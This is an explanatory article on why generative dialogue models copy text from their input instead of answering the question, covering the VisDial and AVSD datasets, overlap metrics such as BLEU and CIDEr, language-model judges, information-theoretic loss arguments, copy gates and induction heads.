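# Text copying shortcuts in generative dialogue models: why models repeat input text instead of reasoning about the question

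## What it means for a dialogue model to copy instead of answer

A generative dialogue model writes its replies one word at a time, choosing a likely next word given everything before it. In training, such a model can learn a copying shortcut, which means it repeats text from its input (the question, a caption or an earlier turn) because such text often matched the correct answer in training, whether or not it answers the current question. Researchers have studied this shortcut mostly in systems that converse about images and short videos, and more recently in text assistants.

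*Information-Theoretic Text Hallucination Reduction for Video-grounded Dialogue* (Yoon, Yoon and colleagues, 2022) gives an example. Asked "what are they both wearing?" about a video, the model answered "they both have black hair". The reference answer, which a human wrote and researchers use for training and scoring, was "they are both wearing regular clothes". Yoon and colleagues attribute the mistake to the dialogue history, which is the caption and the earlier questions and answers that the model received along with the video. The model's sentence is fluent and may well be true of the two people, but it doesn't answer the question.

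### How a model writes an answer

Language models work on tokens, which are words or parts of words. *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) defines a language model as a system that assigns a probability to each possible next word, given the words so far. In its example, the model continues "so long and thanks for" by giving "all" a probability of 0.44, "the" 0.33, "your" 0.15 and "that" 0.08. The program picks one of these words, adds it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. On this account, an answer is a probable continuation of a question, and models produce answers because their training text contains many questions followed by answers.

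Training uses the same probabilities. Developers feed the model real text and penalise it more when it gave a lower probability to the token that came next. The penalty, called the cross-entropy loss, is the negative logarithm of that probability. In the example, the loss is −ln 0.44, or about 0.82, if the next word was "all", and −ln 0.08, or about 2.53, if it was "that". An algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the average loss. At every step the model receives the correct preceding text, even if it would have written something else. The textbook's chapter *Large Language Models* calls this practice teacher forcing.

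For a conversation about a video, the loss on one reference answer of *m* tokens is

$$L = -\sum_{t=1}^{m} \log P(a_t \mid v, h, q, a_{<t})$$

where *v* is the video, *h* the history, *q* the question, and *a*<sub>t</sub> the token at position *t* of the reference answer. The formula has no term for whether the model used the video, or for where it found a word. Only the probability of each reference token counts.

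For a word in the caption to affect a word in the answer, the model needs some way to carry information from one position in the text to another. In current models that is the job of attention. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in an earlier draft of the textbook, explain it with a sentence about a chicken that didn't cross the road because "it" was too tired. The model represents every token as a list of numbers, a vector. To work out a vector for "it", attention compares "it" with the tokens up to that point, turns the comparison scores into weights that add up to one, and sums the vectors in those proportions:

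$$a_i = \sum_{j \le i} \alpha_{ij} x_j$$

Here *x*<sub>j</sub> is the vector of token *j* and α<sub>ij</sub> is its weight. "Chicken" and "road" get large weights because "it" could refer to either. Real models include learned matrices in this sum, so the numbers used to compare tokens differ from the numbers passed on. They also run many of these operations in parallel and in successive layers.

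In a dialogue model, the same attention operation covers the caption, the earlier turns, the question and the answer so far. It lets the model connect "she" in a question with the woman in an earlier turn, but it can also carry a word from that turn into an answer where it doesn't belong. Because attention does both, a large attention weight on the history doesn't prove that the model has made a mistake.

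### Conversations about images and videos

Most of the early evidence came from two tasks in grounded dialogue, where a model must base its answers on a source outside the conversation.

Das, Kottur and colleagues introduced the image task and its dataset, VisDial, in *Visual Dialog* (2016). They paired workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid jobs, in a live chat. One worker saw only a one-line caption of a photograph and asked questions to imagine the scene. The other saw both the caption and the photograph and answered the questions. A full conversation had ten questions. A model takes the answerer's place and receives the image, the caption, the earlier questions with their human answers, and a new question.

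Scoring free text is hard, so Das and colleagues had models rank 100 candidate answers. The candidates include the human answer, the answers to 50 similar questions about other images, the 30 most common answers in the dataset, and random answers to fill the list. A generative model ranks them by the probability it assigns to each. Discriminative models only score candidates and cannot write an answer. In image dialogue, copying therefore often shows up as a candidate that shares words with the dialogue history and ranks too high.

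*Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog* (Alamri, Cartillier and colleagues, 2019) introduced the video task and its dataset, AVSD. The videos show people acting out short scripts of everyday activity at home. For each dialogue, one person saw three still frames from the video, asked ten questions and then wrote a summary. A second person, who had watched the video and read the script, answered the questions. The model gets the video, its sound, the script, the earlier turns and the new question. Alamri and colleagues also ranked 100 candidate answers, while Yoon and colleagues and the systems they compare generate the answer. *Dialog System Technology Challenge 7* (2019) describes a public competition that used a slightly smaller release, with 7,659 dialogues for training, 1,787 for validation and 1,710 for testing. The competition included a text-only task in which entrants could not use the videos.

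| | VisDial (version 0.9) | AVSD |
|---|---|---|
| Source material | 123,287 photographs | 11,816 videos, about 30 seconds each |
| Question-answer pairs | 1,232,870 | 118,160 |
| Average question | 5.1 words | 7.9 words |
| Average answer | 2.9 words | 9.4 words |
| Questions with a pronoun or similar back-reference | 38% | 55.2% |

Answer length probably matters most, because many VisDial answers are just "yes", "no", a number or a colour, while a nine-word AVSD answer is a sentence that can contain whole phrases from the input.

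The dialogue history also helps an AVSD model a great deal. With the question alone, the model of Alamri and colleagues ranked the correct answer at 7.63 on average. Adding the history improved the average rank to 4.72, and adding video and sound as well improved it only to 4.39. Alamri and colleagues find this natural because so many questions refer back to earlier turns. That explanation is reasonable, but the ranks would improve in the same way if the model were matching words from the history, so these figures can't show whether it is resolving references or matching words.

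Copying should be less of a risk in VisDial. Das and colleagues argue that the answer to a question is never in the past dialogue, because people wouldn't ask a question that had already been answered. *Two Causal Principles for Improving Visual Dialog* (Qi, Niu and colleagues, 2019) goes further and states that the workers were not allowed to copy earlier turns, although Das and colleagues describe a free chat whose only rule was that the questioner wait for each reply. Either way, earlier turns can contain the same word as the answer, such as "yes", without containing the information needed to tell whether that word is correct for the current question.

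### Copying shortcuts and their neighbours

Yoon and colleagues define "text hallucination" as "indiscriminate text-copying from input texts without an understanding of the question". They see it both when the video doesn't answer the question and when it does. For example, a person who couldn't tell from the video whether a man places a towel and clothes anywhere would say so, but the model assembles an answer from the input text. The model also gave a wrong answer from the text when asked whether a man wears glasses, although the video showed the right one. Qi and colleagues found a similar problem in VisDial, where models rank candidate answers. The word "sink" in the dialogue history made answers containing "sink" rank higher for a question that had nothing to do with sinks.

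Much copying is useful because the repeated text does answer the user. *Incorporating Copying Mechanism in Sequence-to-Sequence Learning* (Gu, Lu and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of a user who says "my name is Chandralekha" and gets the reply "Nice to meet you, Chandralekha". Unlike Yoon, Gu and colleagues complained that models of the time copied too badly. Their model, CopyNet, gives each word a score for generating it from the vocabulary and a score for copying it from the input, then adds the two to get the word's probability. The scores share a fixed total, so more probability for copying leaves less for generating. On an artificial task that required reproducing a random string inside a fixed pattern, CopyNet got 93.7% of the outputs exactly right, compared with 69.4% for a model with attention and 3.3% for a plain model. Gu and colleagues compare copying to rote memory, which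 needs less understanding but keeps the wording exact. *A Copy-Augmented Sequence-to-Sequence Architecture Gives Good Performance on Task-Oriented Dialogue* (2017) describes a model that learned to copy only the database items mentioned in the conversation.

A more recent paper, *Copy-Paste to Mitigate Large Language Model Hallucinations* (Long, Wu and colleagues, 2025), makes a stronger case for copying. It studies systems that retrieve documents and give them to a language model along with the question, and it measures copying by coverage and density. Coverage is the share of the answer's tokens that lie in copied fragments. Density is the sum of the squared fragment lengths divided by the length of the answer, so long quotations count for more. A ten-word answer with one copied run of five words has a coverage of 0.5 and a density of 2.5. If the five copied words are separate, the coverage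 is the same but the density drops to 0.5. Across the answers of six models to 839 questions, more copying was associated with fewer statements that the documents did not support. The researchers then used 365 examples to train a model to prefer high-copying answers. On FaithEval, a test whose documents contain deliberately false statements, a version built on Llama-3-8B scored 92.8%, against 80.2% for the best competing method.

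A high score on that test means the model follows the document even where the document is wrong. This can be what the user wants from a retrieval system, where the text is the evidence. In a conversation about a video, the evidence is the video, and the caption and earlier answers are other people's remarks about it. Whether a large overlap is a fault therefore depends on whether the copied text bears on the question.

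Two other behaviours look like copying shortcuts but have different sources. A model can loop on its own output. Each token it writes becomes part of the text it continues from, and if the program always picks the most probable token, the result is often repetitive, as in this invented example, "the man walks to the door and walks to the door and walks to the door". The repeated words come from the answer itself, not from the user's input. A model can also recite its training data, the subject of *Retracing the Past* (2025). For example, a chatbot might reproduce the opening page of a famous novel that nobody in the conversation has quoted.

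The last related concept is the language prior, a model's expectation of which words come next based on text patterns alone. Unlike copying, it doesn't depend on any particular piece of input text. Das and colleagues report an example from VQA, an older dataset of single questions about images. For questions that begin "Do you see a...", answering "yes" without reading the rest or looking at the image scores 87%, because the people who wrote the questions could see the image and mostly asked about things that were there. VisDial weakens this pattern by hiding the image from the questioner, and "yes" makes up only 46.96% of its yes-or-no answers, against 61.40% in VQA. In AVSD, a model that received no question, history or video and had learned only which answers are common still ranked the correct answer 28.54 out of 100 on average, where chance would give about 50.

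### Why one answer rarely settles it

A copying shortcut is defined partly by why the model repeated the text, but the output shows only that it did. For example, a model that answers just "yes" in an image dialogue may have done so because it found the object in the image, because it picked up an earlier "yes", or because "yes" is a common answer to questions of that form. Qi and colleagues suspect that the model picked up an earlier "yes" in cases where the right answer was "no".

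Longer answers have the same problem. In one AVSD conversation, the questioner asks "Does she say anything?" and the human answers "No she doesn't say anything". A model could write that sentence after processing the whole soundtrack, or by turning the question into a denial. Counting the words an answer shares with the question can even lead to the wrong conclusion. In the clothing example, four of the six words in the correct answer also occur in the question, compared with two of the five in "they both have black hair".

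Yoon and colleagues trained a model to copy less, but when asked "what kind of noise", it answered "i can hear some noise", a phrase already in the dialogue history. They concede that the answer is plausible but still count it as a failure. They suspect that the model had too little information about the sound, since it received 128 numbers for the sound at each moment and 2,048 for each of two kinds of visual information. Their verdict seems right, mainly because the answer doesn't say what kind of noise it was. The same copied phrase would have been a good answer if the question had been whether there was any noise.

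The model had the video as well as the dialogue history, so the words "black hair" could also have come from the video if both people in it have dark hair. In that case, the fault would lie in how the model handled the question. A better check is to delete the words from the history and ask again. If the new answer doesn't mention black hair, the history supplied it. It takes many examples to tell whether the model used those words out of a habit from training.

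## Why reference answers repeat the input, and how scoring rewards copying

Reference answers repeat words from the input partly because people repeat words in conversation and partly because of how researchers collected the two main datasets. This overlap rewards copying in training. The usual scores make copying hard to notice because they count words shared with the reference answer, so they can rate a wrong answer as highly as a good one.

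### What each participant could see

| | VisDial | AVSD |
|---|---|---|
| Questioner saw | A one-line caption | Three frames, from the beginning, middle and end of the video |
| Answerer saw | The photograph and the same caption | The whole video and its script |
| Questioner's task | Ask questions to imagine the scene better | Investigate what happens from beginning to end |
| Answerer's task | Reply naturally and conversationally | Give the partner a good idea of what happens |

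In VisDial, both workers read the caption, so its words could appear in the questions as well as the answers. Das and colleagues noticed that questioners usually asked first about things the caption mentioned. Given the caption "An elephant walking away from a pool in an exhibit", one questioner asked "Is there only 1 elephant?"

In AVSD only the answerer read the script, so its wording entered the conversation through the answers. The model then receives the same script at the start of its dialogue history. In one script from Alamri and colleagues, a man fixes the comforter on a bed and inspects a picture frame on the nightstand. When the questioner asked what he starts off doing, the answerer wrote "He is fixing his comforter on the bed". The next answer was that he "checks the picture frame on the nightstand". A model could put together most of both answers from the script without using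 the video, and both would be correct.

The frames and the instructions also affected the questions. *Audio Visual Scene-Aware Dialog (AVSD) Challenge at DSTC7* (2018) explains that the frames already showed the questioner the setting and people's appearance, which left events to ask about. Alamri and colleagues also found that workers told to "chat about the video" asked a lot about the setting and people's appearance, while workers told to "investigate what is happening" asked more about actions. Actions usually take a whole sentence to describe, so questions about them probably led to longer answers.

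### Where the shared words come from

The most obvious reason reference answers repeat the input is that they are full sentences. Alamri and colleagues wanted complete, explanatory responses and asked answerers for more detail than "yes" or "no". They report that the dataset has no one-word answers. The easiest way to turn "no" into a sentence is to restate the question, and many answerers did so. For example, the answer to "Does she speak in the video?" was "No she does not speak in the video". Even answerers who didn't know the answer could repeat much of the question, as in "I can't tell what nationality he is", where the last four words come from the question.

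Answerers in VisDial could give short answers. Das and colleagues counted 149,367 answers that were only "yes" or "no", about twice the 76,346 that started with one of these words and added something.

Some overlap is unavoidable because the speakers are talking about the same people and things. If a question is about a man, the answer will probably contain "he" or "the man". In VisDial, 19% of answers and 98% of dialogues contain at least one pronoun. Shared words of this kind are weak evidence of copying.

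People also reuse each other's wording, which linguists call lexical entrainment. In one AVSD conversation, the answerer said that a girl "looks into the pantry". The questioner later picked up the word "pantry" and asked "What does she do at the pantry?", and the answerer repeated the whole earlier phrase in the reply "She looks into the pantry with a flashlight".

Sometimes an answerer repeated an entire earlier answer. Asked what happened after a man walked in and left the door open, one wrote "The man just stands by the door", and wrote it again when asked how the video ended. A model that copied the first answer would have matched the second reference answer exactly. Two different questions in AVSD can therefore have the same answer, so the view of Das and colleagues that past dialogue never contains the answer to a new question doesn't carry over to this dataset.

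Answerers also have personal habits. Das and colleagues found that the dialogue history helped participants pick out the human answer partly because it showed how that answerer tended to reply. Scoring that counts only the recorded answer as correct can therefore favour a model that uses the history, even if the model has no more information about the image.

### How BLEU and CIDEr count words

The AVSD competitions scored generated answers with BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE-L and CIDEr, all of which measure word overlap with reference answers. BLEU, which researchers developed for machine translation, looks at n-grams, or runs of *n* words. For each length *n*, it takes the share of the answer's n-grams that also occur in the reference, called *p*<sub>n</sub>. An n-gram that the answer repeats counts only as often as it occurs in the reference. BLEU-*N* is then

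$$\text{BLEU-}N = B \cdot (p_1 p_2 \cdots p_N)^{1/N}, \qquad B = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c \ge r \\ e^{\,1 - r/c} & \text{if } c < r \end{cases}$$

where *c* is the number of words in the answer and *r* the number in the reference. The factor *B* lowers the score of short answers, which could otherwise get a perfect score with one safe word. For a whole test set, the program adds up the matches and the lengths of all the answers before it computes the score.

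In a constructed example, the question is "is he wearing glasses?", the reference is "no he is not wearing glasses", and the model answers "yes he is wearing glasses". Four of the answer's five words occur in the reference, so *p*<sub>1</sub> is 0.8. The answer is one word shorter than the reference, so *B* is exp(1 − 6/5) = exp(−0.2), or about 0.819. BLEU-1 is therefore about 0.655. All four matching words also occur in the question, so the model could get this score without any information about the man.

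A good answer can get the same score. For the question about what two people are wearing, the model that Yoon and colleagues trained to copy less wrote "they are wearing regular shirts". The reference was "they are both wearing regular clothes". Four of the answer's five words match, and it is one word shorter than the reference, so BLEU-1 is again 0.655. The table also includes a correct one-word answer to the constructed question, and the "black hair" answer from the model without the extra training.

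| Answer | Good answer? | BLEU-1 | BLEU-2 | BLEU-4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| yes he is wearing glasses | No | 0.655 | 0.518 | 0 |
| no | Yes | 0.007 | 0 | 0 |
| they are wearing regular shirts | Yes | 0.655 | 0.518 | 0 |
| they both have black hair | No | 0.327 | 0 | 0 |

BLEU-4 is zero in every row because no answer shares a run of three or four words with its reference. Some programs add a small amount to the counts to avoid such zeros. The correct "no" scores lowest on BLEU-1 because it is five words shorter than its reference. A model therefore gets a higher BLEU-1 score by restating the question with the wrong answer than by giving the right answer in one word.

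CIDEr gives more weight to rare words. It represents each sentence as a list of numbers, one for each n-gram. The number is the n-gram's frequency in the sentence multiplied by a weight that is larger if few reference texts in the dataset contain it. CIDEr then takes the cosine similarity between the answer *a* and each of the *m* references *s*<sub>j</sub>:

$$\text{CIDEr}_n = \frac{1}{m} \sum_{j=1}^{m} \frac{g_n(a) \cdot g_n(s_j)}{\lVert g_n(a) \rVert \, \lVert g_n(s_j) \rVert}$$

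The final score is the average of the scores for each run length, usually one to four words. Common scoring software multiplies this average by ten, so AVSD results can exceed 1.

Giving rare words more weight can make the scoring of yes-or-no answers worse, even though rare words carry most of the content. Suppose, again as a constructed example, that "glasses", "regular", "shirts" and "clothes" have a weight of 4, "wearing" has 2 and every other word has 1. On single words, the wrong answer about glasses then scores 0.94 and the good answer about shirts only 0.57. "Yes", "no" and "not" are so common that getting them wrong barely lowers the score, while using "shirts" in place of "clothes" lowers it a lot.

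Das and colleagues and Alamri and colleagues, who built the datasets, both cited evidence that overlap scores agree poorly with human judgements of dialogue, and they chose ranking for that reason.

The caption seems to matter more when the score counts matching words. In the ranking test of Alamri and colleagues, adding the script to the question improved the average rank of the correct answer by only 0.36 places, which they did not consider significant. Yoon and colleagues list results for systems that generate answers. One of these, JSTL, had a CIDEr score of 0.966 without the caption and 1.118 with it. Another, SCGA, went from 1.024 to 1.123 on a later test set. Copied phrasing can't account for all of that gain, because the caption also gives a model information about the video, and the systems differ in ways other than their scoring.

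### The overlap study

Yoon and colleagues instead used BLEU to measure how closely answers resemble the input. On the AVSD validation data, they compared the input texts with the answers that existing systems predicted, and then with the reference answers. The predictions overlapped with the input more than the references did. They concede that readers may take this for granted, so they repeated the comparison with only the incorrect predictions. The difference was then clearer, which they took as proof of text hallucination.

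The conclusion depends on what "incorrect" means. A footnote defines an incorrect prediction as one with a BLEU score below 0.1, without specifying which of BLEU-1 to BLEU-4 it refers to. Nobody checked the answers against the videos for this comparison.

The choice of BLEU variant strongly affects which answers count as correct. Under BLEU-1, "they both have black hair" and "yes he is wearing glasses" would count as correct. Under BLEU-4 without adjustment for zeros, "they are wearing regular shirts" would count as incorrect. Many good answers would probably be marked incorrect in the same way, since MTN, one of the systems in the study, had a BLEU-4 score of only 0.128 on the test data when each answer had a single reference.

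With either version, the threshold selects answers whose wording differs from the reference. The study can therefore show that these answers still resemble the input, as they would if the model had a copying habit, but it can't show that they were false or that copying made them so. It may even miss typical copying errors, because a false answer that restates the question often shares many words with the reference.

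The threshold could also widen the gap by itself. References that repeat the question are easier to match than references full of new words, so low-scoring predictions will tend to come from questions whose references overlap little with the input. Even a model that always took the same share of its words from the input would then seem to copy more, relative to the references, in the "incorrect" group. A much stronger test would be to have people mark which answers were wrong, then compare overlap for questions with similar references.

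### Scoring against several valid answers

A single reference is a poor standard because people describe the same thing differently. Alamri and colleagues asked four people to summarise each half-minute video and compared one summary with the other three. BLEU-1 was 0.638, but BLEU-4 was only 0.191.

For this reason, the AVSD test sets used in the competitions have six reference answers per question. The number of references has a large effect on scores. Yoon and colleagues measured a BLEU-1 of 0.357 for MTN with one reference, while the published figure with six is 0.731. Additional references make a good paraphrase more likely to match, but also a copied phrase.

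VisDial had only one recorded answer for each question. Massiceti, Kulharia and colleagues (2020) argued in *A Revised Generative Evaluation of Visual Dialogue* that ranking this answer among 100 candidates is a bad way to judge a model that is supposed to write its own. They estimated that a typical candidate list contains about 12 answers similar enough to the recorded one to be plausible, and a model loses points for ranking any of the others above it. They also looked at a subset of questions for which four or five people had marked every acceptable candidate. In 20.69% of the validation questions, none of these people had accepted the recorded answer.

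Massiceti and colleagues instead have the model generate an answer, then compare that answer with a set of valid ones. For questions with human marks, the set contained the recorded answer and every candidate that at least one person had accepted, for an average of 12.77 answers. For the other questions, they built sets automatically by fitting a statistical model of which answers go with which questions to the marked data, then keeping the candidates closest to the recorded answer. These sets were smaller, averaging 7.17 answers, and 62% of their members were also in the human sets. When online workers removed answers they thought unsuitable, they kept 71% of the answers in the automatic sets and 81% of those in the human sets.

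Massiceti and colleagues used CIDEr and METEOR to compare a generated answer with a set of reference answers. METEOR combines the share of the answer's words that match the reference with the share of the reference's words that match the answer, and lowers the score if the matches are scattered. The researchers also turned sentences into vectors and measured the distance between them, so that different words with similar meanings can count as close.

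RvA had led on every ranking measure, but HCIAE-G-DIS scored higher on almost all of the new measures when neither model used beam search, a method that keeps several partial answers as it builds the final one. On the human sets, HCIAE-G-DIS had a METEOR score of 0.676, compared with 0.533 for RvA.

This fixes the unfair treatment of paraphrases better than the reward for copying. "Yes he is wearing glasses" still shares most of its words with any full-sentence denial, and some of the vector measures average the vectors of all the words, so changing one or two words changes the score only slightly. Another weakness is that the method for building the automatic sets doesn't use the image, so a set can include an answer that fits the question but is false for that photograph.

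### Model judges and answer matching

By 2026, researchers often had another language model grade open-ended answers. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (2026) describes this practice as common where comparison with a reference works poorly. A model judge can in principle tell that "yes" and "no" contradict each other, but it may still be too generous to an answer that echoes the prompt. The closest evidence comes from search engines, where models judge whether a passage is relevant to a query.

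*LLMs can be Fooled into Labelling a Document as Relevant* (Alaofi, Scholer and colleagues, 2025) compared the relevance labels of nine models with those of human assessors. Passages that GPT-4 wrongly labelled relevant contained 80% of the query's words on average, compared with 74% for passages that really were relevant and 69% for those it correctly rejected. For all nine models, the passages wrongly labelled relevant contained more query words than those correctly rejected. Adding query words to random or irrelevant passages strongly influenced the labels.

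Yu, Li and colleagues (2026) later tested the effect of repeating a query separately from that of answering it. In *When LLM Judges Inflate Scores*, they took passages that both people and the model had marked as not relevant and added one sentence to the start of each. For the query "do goldfish grow", one version began with "These orange cyprinids continue to increase in size throughout their lifespan", which answers the query without using its words. Another began with a sentence about word grouping that used "goldfish" and "grow", and a third began with the query itself.

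Most of the four models gave the passages with a real answer a middling label and rarely the highest one. When the bare query was added to irrelevant passages, Gemma-3-4B labelled most of them "perfectly relevant", while Mistral-7B and Qwen-3-8B were fairly resistant. Repeating the question therefore earned higher labels from Gemma than answering it. The comparison is a little unfair to the answers because they used unnatural wording, such as "orange cyprinid" for a goldfish. The models were also small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and they were grading passages, not conversational replies. Yu and colleagues have shown that a judge can have this bias, and the differences between their models suggest that anyone using a judge for dialogue should test the specific model they use.

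Other findings suggest that judges don't favour overlap in general. *Blind to the Human Touch* (2026) found that judges comparing summaries preferred model-written texts over human ones more strongly when the two shared fewer words. However, this result concerns overlap with a human text, so it doesn't show how judges treat answers that repeat the prompt. Judges can also respond to cues unrelated to the wording. *The Silent Judge* (Mariorivad, 2025) found that GPT-4o and Gemini-2.5-Flash favoured answers labelled as new or as written by an expert.

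A judge without the video or a reference answer can't tell whether the man wears glasses. In answer matching, the grading model sees the question and a reference answer, and judges only whether the new answer means the same as the reference. Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025), in *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, tested this on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check. They measured agreement with the program by Scott's π, which corrects for chance and equals 1 for perfect agreement. DeepSeek v3 reached 0.72 when it judged answers without a reference and 0.98 when it matched them to one. A model with only 1.7 billion parameters reached 0.97 as a matcher, while multiple-choice scoring reached 0.26. On two sets of exam questions that people had graded by hand, recent models used as matchers agreed with the human graders about as well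 as the graders agreed with each other.

A matcher should reject "yes he is wearing glasses" no matter how many words it shares with the reference. But Chandak and colleagues require questions specific enough that correct answers differ only in wording, and they suggest listing several correct answers where that would help. Many AVSD questions are much less specific. "What does he do next?" can have several true answers about the same video, and a matcher given only one would mark the others wrong.

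## How training on overlapping text produces copying

Reference answers share many words with the dialogue history, so a model can lower its training loss by favouring those words before it has learned to use the question or the video. Information theory provides a way to calculate how much this can lower the loss.

### What a model can gain without the question

Entropy measures how hard something is to guess. If *A* is the next word of the answer and *p*(*a*) is the probability that this word is *a*, the entropy of *A* is

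$$\mathrm{Ent}(A) = -\sum_a p(a)\,\ln p(a)$$

This is the average cross-entropy loss of the best possible guesser, whose probabilities match the true ones. With natural logarithms, the unit is the nat. Textbooks usually write entropy as *H*, but in these formulas *H* stands for the dialogue history.

Mutual information is the amount by which one thing makes another easier to guess. For the answer and the history, it is

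$$I(A;H) = \mathrm{Ent}(A) - \mathrm{Ent}(A \mid H)$$

where Ent(*A* | *H*) is the entropy that remains, on average, once the guesser has the history. The question *Q* and the video *V* can then reduce the loss further, by *I*(*A*; *Q*, *V* | *H*) = Ent(*A* | *H*) − Ent(*A* | *H*, *Q*, *V*). Adding the two reductions gives the chain rule:

$$I(A;\, H, Q, V) = I(A;H) + I(A;\, Q, V \mid H)$$

A question-blind model, which never receives *Q*, can still earn the whole first term.

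Suppose the next word of the reference answer is one of 20 history words with probability 0.6, and otherwise one of 10,000 other words, with all the words in each group equally likely. A model that spreads its probability evenly over all 10,020 words has a loss of ln 10,020, or about 9.21 nats. A question-blind model with the history can give each history word a probability of 0.6/20 = 0.03 and each other word 0.4/10,000 = 0.00004. Its average loss is

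$$-0.6 \ln 0.03 - 0.4 \ln 0.00004 \approx 2.10 + 4.05 = 6.15 \text{ nats}$$

The model has removed a third of the loss without using any information about what the user asked. If the history words differ between dialogues, so that every word is equally common across the dataset, the reduction of 3.06 nats is exactly the mutual information *I*(*A*; *H*).

The figure of 0.6 is realistic for ordinary text. In *Copy-Paste Language Models*, Godey and Artzi (2026) found that about 60% of the tokens in FineWeb-Edu, a popular collection of training text, had already appeared earlier in the same context of about 4,000 tokens. The example still overstates how much copying helps, because narrowing a word down to 20 candidates is much more useful than narrowing it down to everything in 4,000 tokens.

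By the same numbers, each history word is 750 times as probable as each other word, so a program that always picks the most probable word will pick a history word every time. The reference answers use one only 60% of the time. This may be part of why Yoon and colleagues found more overlap with the input in predicted answers than in human ones.

The chain rule doesn't show what a network learns first, since it holds equally well with the question in the first term and the history in the second. The history term also includes useful copying, such as repeating a name from an earlier turn. Words copied from the question count toward the question term, even if the model has only turned "Does she speak in the video?" into a denial. The formula measures how much the inputs could help someone guess the answer, not whether a model understood them. The true probabilities are unknown for real dialogues,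 so using these quantities in training requires estimating them, as Yoon and colleagues do with a neural network.

### Why a model may stop at copying

The training loss rewards the second term too. If the question and the video narrowed the next word down to four equally likely candidates, the loss would fall by a further 4.77 nats, from 6.15 to ln 4 (1.39 nats), which is more than the fall from using the history. An ideal learner with unlimited data would make both reductions and wouldn't answer a question about clothes with a remark about hair.

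The objection is right about ideal learners, but real networks learn gradually, and the order in which they learn things matters. Favouring words from the dialogue history improves predictions in every dialogue, whatever the topic, whereas connecting the word "wearing" with particular patterns in the video helps only when someone asks about clothes. The network is therefore likely to learn to copy first.

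Once a model has learned to copy, training does less to teach it anything else. If copying already gives the reference word a probability of 0.9, the remaining loss is only 0.105 nats, and training adjusts the model's score for that word in proportion to the missing 0.1. Examples that copying gets right therefore do little to teach the model to reason about the question. Most of the correction has to come from examples where copying fails, and a dataset may have few of them. The smaller AVSD release had about 77,000 training answers, all of which can teach a general copying habit, but only some of them concern any particular kind of visual detail.

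The model's video input sets another limit. Systems of this period received features, which are lists of numbers that another network had extracted from the video, and a model can't recover a detail that the extraction lost. Even an ideal learner would then gain less than the full second term. In the ranking test of Alamri and colleagues, video and sound added little once the model had the history. That small gain could come from poor features or from a history that already described most of the video.

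### Copying built into the network

Between 2016 and 2018, researchers gave many text generators a separate route for copying. The usual design mixes two sets of probabilities:

$$P(w) = (1-\lambda)\,P_{\text{gen}}(w) + \lambda \sum_{i:\,x_i = w} \alpha_i$$

Here *P*<sub>gen</sub>(*w*) is the probability of generating word *w* from the general vocabulary. The weight α<sub>i</sub> is the share of the copying probability assigned to position *i* of the input, and the sum adds the weights at all positions where *w* occurs. The gate λ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much copying contributes to the final probability. For example, if "pantry" occurs twice in the input with weights of 0.3 and 0.2, the gate is 0.6 and *P*<sub>gen</sub> is 0.001, "pantry" has a probability of 0.4 × 0.001 + 0.6 × 0.5, or about 0.30.

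In *Explicit State Tracking with Semi-Supervision for Neural Dialogue Generation*, Jin, Lei and colleagues (2018) built a dialogue system on Gu and colleagues' CopyNet, which has no separate gate. To keep track of the conversation, their model first wrote a short string of keywords, copying from its own previous response and the user's latest message. When it wrote the reply, it could copy from the keywords as well as from the previous response and the message.

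The formula shows directly how training on overlapping text encourages copying. If *P*<sub>copy</sub>(*w*) stands for the sum, the effect of the gate on the log-probability of a reference word is

$$\frac{\partial \ln P(w)}{\partial \lambda} = \frac{P_{\text{copy}}(w) - P_{\text{gen}}(w)}{P(w)}$$

Training therefore opens the gate whenever the reference word was more probable by copying than by generation, whether or not the word answers the question. In the example with 20 history words, if the generation route covers only the 10,000 other words and the gate has one fixed value, the loss is lowest at λ = 0.6, which is the share of reference words that come from the history. A real gate can vary from word to word, so a model can learn to close it when copying would be wrong, but it needs training examples that show when that is.

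Some designs make it unnecessarily hard for a model to copy the right words. *History-Aware Hierarchical Transformer for Multi-session Open-domain Dialogue System* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2023) describes a chatbot that can switch to words from earlier conversations with the same user. In the paper's formula, the switch depends on the reply so far, but the probabilities of the history words stay the same throughout the reply. The model can therefore adjust when it uses the history, but not which history words it favors next. Human judges rated how relevant its replies were to the history at 0.33 on a scale from 0 to 3, which was better than the best competitor's 0.21 but low for a system designed around the history.

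Godey and Artzi have since revived the idea for modern language models of 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters (adjustable internal numbers). The models learned when to open the gate from the ordinary next-token loss alone, without labels showing which words to copy. On standard tests, the 1.7-billion-parameter models improved most on LAMBADA, by 2.5 to 4.0 points, where the missing last word often occurs earlier in the passage. Better copying can evidently improve a model overall, since these models also averaged 1.2 to 5.1 points higher on mathematics, coding and instruction following after further training on instructions.

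### Induction heads

Transformers, the attention-based networks behind current language models, learn to copy without a separate copying mechanism. Each layer runs several attention operations in parallel, called heads. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (2022) describes heads that continue patterns from earlier in the text. If token B followed token A earlier and A appears again, these heads make B more probable.

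Suppose the dialogue history contains "they both have black hair", and the model has so far written "they both". The simplest version of the mechanism uses two heads:

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head adds information about the preceding token to each position. The vector for "have" now also carries the information that "both" came before it.
2. In a later layer, the induction head starts from the latest token, "both", and looks for positions whose preceding token was "both". It finds "have" and gives it a large attention weight.
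3. The head passes information about "have" to the output, which raises the probability of "have" as the next word.

The same steps then lead from "have" to "black" and from "black" to "hair". This is only an illustration, since Yoon and colleagues' example doesn't show what happened inside their network. Matching one word could support either the wrong answer or the correct one, because the question was "what are they both wearing?" and "wearing" also follows "both" in the reference answer.

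Experiments that disable heads show that models rely heavily on these circuits to predict tokens from the prompt. In *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025), models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters learned to predict artificial token sequences from the prompt, but did no better than chance with their induction heads switched off. A 3-billion-parameter model stayed above chance but got much worse, and switching off the same number of other heads had little effect. The second stage also depends on the first. In *What Survives the Reset* (2026), removing both previous-token heads from a small model cut one induction head's score from 0.70 to 0.01.

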